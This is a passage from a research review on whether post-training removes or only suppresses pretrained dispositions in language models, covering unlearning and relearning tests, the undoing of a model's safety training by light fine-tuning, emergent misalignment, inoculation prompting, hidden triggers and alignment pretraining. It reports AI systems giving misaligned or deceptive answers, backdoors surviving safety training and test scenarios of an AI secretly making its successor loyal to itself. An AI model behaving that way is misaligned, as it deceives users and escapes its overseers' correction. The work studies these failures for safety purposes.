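Changing the pretraining data can also make safety behaviour more durable. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on mathematics problems nearly quadrupled the success of attacks on standard models, but raised it only slightly for models that had learned about safety during pretraining. This is what elasticity predicts, since returning to a safe starting point would do little harm. However, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that a model with standard pretraining withstood later fine-tuning better if it had learned from a safety-pretrained teacher than if it had received ordinary safety post-training. Safety can evidently be made more durable without changing the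 model's own pretraining data.

Tice and colleagues tested directly for elasticity and found no sign of it. They continued training their finished models on multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' misalignment generally stayed at its level from the end of post-training, whatever mix of text they had seen in pretraining. This counts against a universal tendency to revert to pretraining, but the test was fairly mild because the multiple-choice questions came from the data used in midtraining. It also measured general misalignment, which may change less easily than refusals do.

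The amount of safety data seems to matter less than the spring comparison suggests. Guo and colleagues' larger safety set was about 40 times the size of the smaller one, yet after full training on 100 harmless examples it reduced unsafe answers only from 85.7% to 59.6% in Llama and from 72.4% to 67.5% in Qwen. Refusal rates aren't compression rates, so this doesn't refute the theorem, but the improvement is small for so much extra data. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that variety matters more. Their four refusal sets used the same prompts, but the single-sentence set probably contained far fewer tokens, so elasticity would treat it as a smaller dataset.

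Recency alone doesn't make learning fragile, either. Guo and colleagues taught Qwen facts from news articles, which raised its score on them from 32.1 to 39.4. Training on 100 harmless examples then lowered the score only to 37.9, so the model kept most of what it had learned. This fits the theories based on narrow behaviour better than the idea that later training simply erases whatever came just before it.

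Huang and colleagues also checked whether models that had returned to their original behaviour made the same predictions as before. They trained Gemma 2 2B on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its safety rate was back at the starting level. In one series of runs, the base model gave each token of the safe answers an average probability of about 25%. After both stages of training, the average was 32% if the safety training had lasted 128 steps and 35% if it had lasted 1,024. Some of this increase over the base model could come from the unsafe training itself, since it used similar prompts, but the higher probability after longer safety training suggests that part of the earlier learning remained. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in models trained on artificial grammars, where fine-tuning suppressed a behaviour long before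 it degraded the representations behind it.

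## Are pretrained dispositions removed or only suppressed?

The amount of training it takes to bring back an old disposition is a better measure of how much of it is left than traces of earlier training in the model's predictions, which don't show this. A suppressed disposition returns with far less training than a model that never had it would need to learn it, while a removed one takes about as much. Researchers can therefore test the layering argument's main claim by comparing these two amounts of training.

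### The relearning test

Suppose developers have trained a behaviour out of one model, and a second model never had it. Both then get the same further training, and *C* is the number of steps each needs to reach the same score. The saving is

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{restore}}}{C_{\text{teach}}}$$

If restoring the behaviour takes 50 steps and teaching it from scratch takes 1,000, the saving is 95%, which means that much of what the behaviour needs was still in the weights. If both take about 1,000 steps, the saving is close to zero and the behaviour was gone. Psychologists measure human memory in a similar way, and *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) applies their term, "savings", to machine learning.

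The comparison model has to differ only in never having learned the behaviour. A network with random weights would learn any behaviour slowly, because it would have to learn the language first. The ideal comparison is a model with the same pretraining minus the text that taught the behaviour, which requires a second pretraining run. Many studies skip the comparison and report only that a behaviour came back quickly. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that without a baseline, the number of training steps can't show whether information was hidden or removed. Large models can also learn entirely new behaviour quickly, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues showed by training an assistant on 1,000 examples.

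The extra training can also teach what it is supposed to uncover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* using Phi-1.5, a small model released before anyone had written the test's questions about fictional authors. After they trained it on 100 to 500 of the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose significantly. The model had no memory of these authors to recover, so it must have learned regularities in how the questions were written.

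Prompts can have the same effect. Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised a biology test, and used that copy to tune a string of tokens. Placing the string in front of the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. So an answer brought out by the right prompt may have come partly from the prompt itself.

### Evidence that old abilities survive

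Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiments on the thin-layer idea in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. In one, they pretrained small models to count how often certain letters appeared in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. The fine-tuned models seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought much of it back. Jain and colleagues called the added part a wrapper, meaning a small, local change on top of an ability that is still intact.

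But the data in that experiment made a wrapper the easiest solution. Fine-tuning a related model did change the underlying computation when the shortcut was unavailable and the training steps were larger. Jain and colleagues used fine-tuning steps 10 to 100 times smaller than those in pretraining, so their result may not apply to the long reinforcement learning runs that companies use now.

They also ran a proper relearning test, with small models that write children's stories. They trained some models to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. The comparison model had never seen a story with a twist in pretraining. Some of the treated models still wrote twists in up to 69% of their stories before the retraining began, so they had an obvious advantage. The fairest comparison is with two models that started at the same level as the control:

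| Model | Stories with a twist before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained out, larger steps | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained out, smaller steps | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The treated models relearned faster, but the control caught up by 3,000 steps. All these percentages are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each comes from about 16 stories. If so, the gap between 56% and 31% is nine stories against five. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the treated models, to a level the comparison models never reached.

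Most later work on this question comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose particular knowledge without retraining it from scratch. Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearned facts could be recovered without re-teaching those same facts. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of major events, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated one, so any recovery on the 157 had to come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Random guessing on the four-option questions scores 25%, which slightly inflates that figure, but most of the information was clearly still there.

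Other experiments also suggest that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. Feng and colleagues describe a result by Łucki and colleagues in which unlearning cut a model's score on sensitive biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on just five examples from outside the material it was meant to forget brought the score back to 62.4%. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) also found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance. These results are much harder to explain as re-teaching, since five examples can't teach a model a field of biology.

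*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes that unlearning mostly changes the few directions along which a model's activations vary most, and leaves the many minor directions alone. Further training easily reverses the changes along the major directions. Newer methods resist relearning better, but *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that even its own method resists it less well than a model retrained without the data to be forgotten.

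### Turning an assistant back into a base model

In August 2025 Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried to reverse the post-training of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI had just released. According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris applied LoRA to three of the model's layers, training about 60 million parameters, equal to 0.3% of the model's total. The training data was about 20,000 ordinary web documents. One pass through them would have been at most about 164 million tokens, which is tiny compared with pretraining.

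The converted model continued text like a base model and stopped reasoning step by step. It also answered requests the original refused and reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried.

Morris's training may have taught the model to write like web documents as well as uncovering something already in it, so the result may be weaker support for a thin layer than it looks. The small size of the update doesn't rule out new learning, since low-rank updates were also enough to hold what reinforcement learning added in the tests that Zhu and colleagues cite. Morris claims to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", not its weights. OpenAI released only the finished models, so outsiders can't measure that error.

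The book passages are the best evidence of recovery, because 20,000 web documents are unlikely to have included them. But they mainly show that memorised text survived post-training, which isn't very surprising. They are weaker evidence of whether the base model's tendencies survived too.

By the same standard, Morris's conversion only suppressed the post-training. The converted model sometimes still answered like a polite chatbot when a prompt was laid out as a conversation. With the original chat format, it could still do reasoning tasks, although somewhat worse.

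### Models that never learned

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest version of the relearning test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster.

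Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the English-only model. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Three models that behaved almost identically therefore learned Korean at different speeds, depending on whether their weights had ever held it. The same thing happened with multiplication and division. This is direct evidence that suppression happens and that behavioural tests can miss it. It is also a problem for definitions like the one in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), which counts knowledge as truly forgotten if the model behaves like one trained without it.

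The result suggests that the problem could be remedied by unlearning something first and then distilling the model into a fresh network. The new network copies what the old one does, but doesn't pick up abilities the old one no longer shows. In Lee and colleagues' tests, distilled models were much slower to relearn the material, and some took nearly as long as models that had never seen it.

Starting from scratch is expensive, so they also tried a partial version that damages the old weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

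$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old weights to replace. Higher values of α made relearning slower, but repairing the model then took more computation. At the strongest settings, the method matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It worked less well on an existing model with 2 billion weights, where it lowered the general knowledge score by about 5 points and did no better overall than some rival methods. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little data for the repair.

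O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested at a larger scale what happens when knowledge is left out of pretraining. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that might contain biology relevant to weapons. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about it. *Deep Ignorance* reports that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undo safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid those safeguards, but didn't give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

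Filtering may become more effective in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from pretraining text instead of whole documents. This worsened their largest models' performance on medical text as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000 would have.

These experiments establish a large difference between knowledge a model never acquired and knowledge that later training hid. They don't establish the same difference for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models hadn't learned the biology, but they could answer questions about it when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The missing knowledge limited what the models could say without making them less inclined to say it.

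Filtering also seems to work less well on tendencies than on precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a filter can keep out precise facts because only a small share of documents contain them, whereas being toxic or going along with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. A model can probably build these tendencies from general skills found throughout its training text.

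If that is right, the relearning test gives an awkward result for many of the dispositions that matter most to safety. A model that had never complied with a harmful request could still learn to do so within a few steps. A model that once had the disposition would then relearn it only slightly faster, so the test would count the disposition as removed even though it could return almost at once. People defending a model care about how quickly bad behaviour returns, but the layering argument also requires that it return because of what pretraining left behind.

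### Does pretraining last longer than later training?

The layering argument also requires what pretraining taught to be harder to remove than what later training taught. Deeb and Roger have some evidence for this. They fine-tuned a model on the birth years of invented people, made it unlearn them, and retrained it on four fifths of them. With two of the three unlearning methods, accuracy on the remaining fifth returned to less than 35% of its original level. A model that had never seen any of the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of the information. With the third method, most of it came back.

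That result comes from only one dataset, and the order of training may not explain the difference. Pretraining typically repeats a well-known fact in many documents and contexts, while the invented birth years appeared only in a narrow set of examples. Facts might be hard to remove because a model learned them in many forms, regardless of the training stage.

Neural networks don't generally protect what they learn first. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) cites a 1989 chapter by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen on catastrophic interference (an older name for catastrophic forgetting) in networks that learn one thing after another. If nothing in the new training rewards the old behaviour, the updates can overwrite it.

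Large language models can lose early learning this way too. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made two models unlearn material, either once or in a series of up to 100 requests. A single round usually did little lasting damage. Some of the longer or more aggressive series ruined the models' general performance, and retraining didn't restore it. However, the retraining used no more data than the models had been made to unlearn, so the result shows only that brief retraining didn't help. Permanently erasing only the intended material was very hard, although it seemed to happen in one case. Later training can therefore destroy what pretraining taught, but it usually destroys much else too.

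Behaviours learned after pretraining can also survive safety training, so whether a disposition persists doesn't depend only on whether it came from pretraining. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training designed to remove it.

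Later training may also suppress what a model learned in safety training. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied models that had become less safe after training on long worked reasoning. Deleting the neurons most associated with reasoning made the models much safer, while deleting a random 20% of neurons had no effect. The researchers concluded that reasoning training masks the models' safety mechanisms without erasing them.

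They then restored safe behaviour with 300 steps of LoRA training on a few network layers. The training used harmful requests without example answers, and cost less than a tenth as much as an earlier method that used 50,000 safe examples. The table shows how often four models gave harmful answers on one benchmark, and their scores on school mathematics.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
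|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% | 0% | 93% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 45% | 1% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill Llama 8B | 33% | 0% | 88% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 23% | 0% | 94% | 94% |

OpenThinker's quick recovery doesn't show that its earlier safety training had survived. OpenThinker came from a safety-trained model, but Li and colleagues mention that the DeepSeek models did not, and the method worked about as well on them. This suggests that a model can become safe this easily without earlier safety training. The DeepSeek models may have picked up some habit of refusing from pretraining text, though, so the comparison isn't perfect.

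The training could also have added safety that the models didn't already have. It moved each model's activations towards those of a copy with its reasoning neurons deleted, and that copy's prompts included a reminder not to produce harmful content. The experiment with deleted neurons is better evidence of masking because it involved no training. Even in that experiment, Li and colleagues used safety data to choose which neurons to spare, and picked the settings that did best on the benchmark in the table. A much better test would apply the same repair to two copies of one base model, only one of which had received safety training before the reasoning training.

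## Does post-training create a character or select one?

A model may relearn a behaviour quickly even if it never had much tendency towards it. Pretraining text is full of liars, nurses and tyrants, and a model that can write all of them needs little training to behave like one. Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model in February 2026. In this view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, or characters with their own traits, beliefs and aims, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Chatbot users are mostly talking to this character, and its traits explain much of what the system does.

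Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. Marks and colleagues therefore attribute goals and beliefs to the characters, not to the network that writes them. They credit this view to earlier work, including Janus's *Simulators*, Andreas (2022), Shanahan and colleagues (2023) and the blogger nostalgebraist (2025).

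Some of the evidence for selection comes from inside the networks. Post-trained models mostly reuse the features that pretraining produced, and seem to reuse its characters too. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations that tracks how much a model behaves like an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans. The reuse isn't complete, though. In one comparison by Minder and colleagues (2025), just under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, and such features often concern refusals or the model's own emotions.

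### Training as evidence

The persona selection model predicts the effects of training on a reply from what sort of character would give that reply. Training should make every character likely to give the reply more probable and the others less probable. The effects can spread far beyond the topic of the training data, because a character's traits also affect its replies on other topics.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers ordinary programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The models then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

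Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Let *M* be the hypothesis that the Assistant is malicious, *B* the hypothesis that it is benign, and *y* a reply containing a flaw nobody asked for:

$$\frac{P(M \mid y)}{P(B \mid y)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(y \mid M)}{P(y \mid B)}$$

Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability on *M*. A malicious programmer would insert a flaw half the time and a benign one 1% of the time, so each flawed example multiplies the odds of *M* by 50. The probability of *M* is 34% after one example and 96% after two. If the user had asked for flawed code to show a class, both characters would probably supply it, say 90% of the time. The examples then don't change the odds, and *M* stays at 1% however many follow.

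Betley and colleagues had run almost the same experiment as a control. They kept the insecure code but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate purpose for it, and the broad misalignment didn't appear.

Fine-tuning isn't exact Bayesian updating. By the arithmetic above, 6,000 examples should make malice a certainty, yet the models gave misaligned answers only a minority of the time. The strict version of this view holds that fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses the base model already had, and Marks and colleagues themselves consider that somewhat too strong for the evidence.

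The explanation also came after the result. Careless programmers who mean no harm probably write most real-world insecure code, so if fine-tuning had produced a kind but sloppy assistant, the persona selection model could have explained that too. Another of Marks and colleagues' examples is less open to this objection. A language model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

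More direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's activations. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that they could adjust to strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

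Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers written from the same content did. It may matter that the villain speaks as the Assistant, though this isn't strictly necessary, because *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models picked up traits from third-person stories about human characters. According to the paper's full title, the assistants resemble those characters. They might resemble villains less, which could explain why the villain stories had less effect.

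In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the persona structure behind emergent misalignment exists before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical replies to read, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, the differences in the model's activations gave directions that reflected who was speaking rather than what was said. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

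These are strong effects, but the model had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that the directions came from pretraining. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The original contrast between insecure code and the educational version did not appear in this model. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the educational version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

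It is also unclear how much of a character emerges. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning partly damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as shifting the Assistant towards a darker character.

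### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers can use the same logic to limit what a model learns from bad examples. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

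Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the emergent misalignment that three datasets otherwise caused, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned code but no flaws didn't help. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the instructions that most strongly produced a behaviour before training best prevented the model from learning it. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with different pretraining data.

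The persona selection model can explain this, because a character who writes flawed code on request is only being obedient. But Tan and colleagues explain it without characters, arguing that the instruction makes the bad reply less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change. The same effect helps keep safety training shallow.

Less reassuringly, the model may learn the bad behaviour as usual but tie it to the instruction. *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Its author fine-tuned copies on bad medical advice with different instructions, then measured misalignment on unrelated questions. A second test scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's medical answers matched the bad advice.

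| Instruction during training | Misaligned answers, instruction removed | Match to bad advice, instruction removed | Match to bad advice, instruction restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 0.765 | not applicable |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% | 0.048 | 0.787 |
| 2,500 paraphrases of that sentence | 16.7% | 0.292 | 0.762 |
| Irrelevant facts, such as one about mosquitoes | 14.3% | 0.473 | 0.772 |

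The untouched model gave misaligned answers 3.7% of the time, so the malicious instruction suppressed misalignment as well as it could. Yet the copy trained with that instruction had learned the bad advice just as well as the copy trained without any instruction, and gave it when the instruction was restored. Even irrelevant facts suppressed more than half of the misalignment, and they can't have made bad advice look like obedience. They also left the model with a new trigger, as factual statements it had never seen in training, including one about piano keys, produced misaligned answers 17% to 25% of the time.

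Restoring the malicious instruction also brought back broad misalignment, at 36.8%, but this is weak evidence because the untouched model reached 39.7% with the same instruction. Both mechanisms probably contribute, but *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that how much of the suppression comes from this kind of conditional learning is hard to determine and seems to depend strongly on the set-up.

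Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same weakness in larger commercial models. GPT-4.1, trained on the educational version of the insecure code, gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they worded the questions like the training requests, the rate rose to 7.1%, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. Diluting the bad data also hid the problem. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation seemed fine in normal use, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to answer inside a code template.

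### A cast instead of an older drive

If a model holds many characters, post-training suppresses all but one of them, and which of the others returns depends on the cue. Fine-tuning on insecure code brings out a malicious character, while old bird names bring out one from the nineteenth century. So what the layering argument calls "suppressed" needn't be a single older drive that resurfaces whenever safety training weakens.

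In an extreme example, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler, but with the training instruction they did so nearly every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. A cue's similarity to the training situation seems to matter more than its literal meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best recovered a suppressed behaviour produced the activations closest to those from training.

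Elasticity therefore predicts that further training will return a model to the pretraining distribution as a whole, while the persona selection model predicts a shift towards whichever character best fits the new data. Emergent misalignment fits persona selection better, since a base model's typical character isn't a villain.

### What lies behind the character?

The persona selection model leaves open whether anything in the network besides the persona has aims. Marks and colleagues describe views ranging from an agent that uses the persona as a mask to a neutral simulator, which they compare to an operating system.

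| View | What directs the system | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Masked agent | The network's own aims, which may be alien | In unusual situations, the system could drop the Assistant and pursue those aims |
| Actor | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant | Departures from the Assistant's traits make sense as the actor's motives |
| Narrative | The story in which the model places the Assistant | A helpful Assistant may turn bad because the plot leads there |
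| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between characters | Each reply is in character, but the choice of character serves a separate goal |
| Neutral simulator | The Assistant alone | Understanding the Assistant's traits is enough to predict its behaviour |

The router is the least familiar of these. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, but the system still misleads the user, and a test for lying characters would miss the deception.

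Only some of these views involve accretion. The masked agent, like the shoggoth in the cartoon, is an older part that survives with goals of its own. A router is a new part built over old ones, but in this case the new part has the troublesome goal and the old characters may be harmless. An actor and the Assistant come from the same cast, so neither has to be older. In the neutral simulator view, the machinery for writing characters survives from pretraining but has no aims that could conflict with the Assistant's.

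Existing evidence weakens both the view that a post-trained model hides an agent with its own goals and the view that it is a pure simulator. Outside a conversation, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do, with no sign of a hidden agent's goals. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is biased towards coin-toss results that suit the Assistant even when it is writing the user's words, where a pure simulator would have no reason to favour the Assistant. The same model always changed the subject when Marks and colleagues gave it the opening of a document on making a biological weapon, with no conversation around it. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, which would be compatible with a looser version of the simulator view. They don't think these observations strongly favour any one view, and that seems right.

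The model proposed by Marks and colleagues is also difficult to refute. AI systems make mistakes that no plausible character would make, such as saying a correct sum is wrong and then, in the next line, that it is right. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to a simulator failing to portray the Assistant accurately, as a novelist might get wrong a fact that a character would know. That explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but if any odd behaviour can count as a bad portrayal, very little could count against the model.

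### Could reinforcement learning produce another kind of agent?

Networks can learn to pursue goals without having learned any characters. Silver and colleagues (2017) trained networks from random weights to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, using no human games. Enough reinforcement learning might therefore give a language model goals that don't come from any character it learned in pretraining.

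Marks and colleagues reply that post-training may mostly bring out what the model learned in pretraining, and that reusing a character is an easy way for a network to fit training data made up of conversations with a helpful assistant. They cite mixed evidence for the first argument. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, but in work by Donoway and colleagues (2025), small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect the first argument to weaken as post-training grows.

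They are less sure what will happen to the second. Training on tasks that no human character fits, such as running hundreds of factories or reading industrial sensors, might favour new machinery. The persona selection model didn't seem to them to become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This informal judgement comes from people who work closely with the models, but it doesn't cover the much larger runs since then.

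Reinforcement learning could also keep the Assistant but gradually distort it until it no longer resembles anyone in the pretraining text. A distorted Assistant would be hard to distinguish from a new agent by its behaviour. A system that seeks power or games its tests might be imitating a kind of person from the pretraining text, or it might have learned that such behaviour earns reward.

### Do models become less human-like?

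*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, May 2026) reports that post-trained models nearly always predicted people's responses in psychology experiments less well than their base models did. The researchers collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, and measured how much probability each model gave to what people did. The result seems to count against the view that post-training only chooses among human characters, since one might expect the resulting models to stay human-like if it did.

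The differences are small but have grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average gap was 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 generation, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period. Post-trained models tend to be more certain of their answers, which would lower their scores on noisy human choices, but Binz and colleagues found that this couldn't be the only cause of the gap.

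A defender of persona selection can reply that the Assistant is supposed to resemble a careful expert rather than an average person. Such an expert wouldn't make the reasoning errors that experiments are designed to catch, which could explain why reasoning was one of the two areas with the largest gaps. The reply is less convincing for the other area, psycholinguistics, which includes tasks like judging whether "bunkpunk" is a word.

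Also, the model's task in the transcripts is to predict the participant, not to answer as the Assistant. A good simulator should be able to do that whatever the Assistant is like. The decline suggests that post-training affects the other characters too, either because the Assistant's traits carry over to them or because the model becomes worse at playing them. Even base models may be worse at playing other people than the theory implies. Adding details such as a participant's age, nationality and education to the prompt barely changed how well any model predicted that person, although these details may matter little for many of the tasks.

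Post-training can also make a model more human-like. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, which its developers had fine-tuned on human responses from earlier experiments. Fine-tuning made it more human-like by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it hadn't trained on. The direction of the change depends on what post-training rewards, and companies have been rewarding correct and helpful answers rather than typical human ones.

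## Does it matter what values are taught during pretraining?

If pretraining gives a model lasting dispositions, changing the pretraining text should change the finished assistant, even when every later stage stays the same. Choosing pretraining text to make a model behave well is called alignment pretraining. Much of the interest in it comes from a worry known as self-fulfilling misalignment. The internet has many stories and essays about AIs that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from them how AIs behave may behave the same way when its prompt identifies it as an AI.

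### Four models that differ only in what they read about AI

Tice and colleagues built their small training pipeline to test this worry. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with nearly all discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the text. Two more models got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

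The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable option and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. On those, the documents about well-behaved AIs cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On the other 1,503 questions, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The documents about badly behaved AIs had much less effect, raising the rate to 51% on the covered questions and leaving it at 40% on the others.

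All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that got the synthetic documents only late in base training. The table shows misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions. The last column shows the results when a prompt tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Synthetic documents | When the model saw them | Base model | After post-training |
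|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 34% |
| None, AI discussion removed | – | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AIs | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AIs | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Well-behaved AIs | After midtraining | 1% | 9% |
| Badly behaved AIs | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Badly behaved AIs | After midtraining | 74% | 43% |

The layering argument predicts a gap like the one between 9% and 34% after identical post-training. But this post-training did little to change the dispositions being tested. With the plainer prompt "You are an AI assistant", it only brought the ordinary model down from 45% to 41%. Its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as toxic text and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. So the experiment shows that values from pretraining can outlast later training aimed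 at something else, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they would outlast training meant to change them.

A model can also get a low score without alignment pretraining. Tice and colleagues gave the same questions to some existing open models of about the same size. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned option 8% of the time.

### Is the earliest training the deepest?

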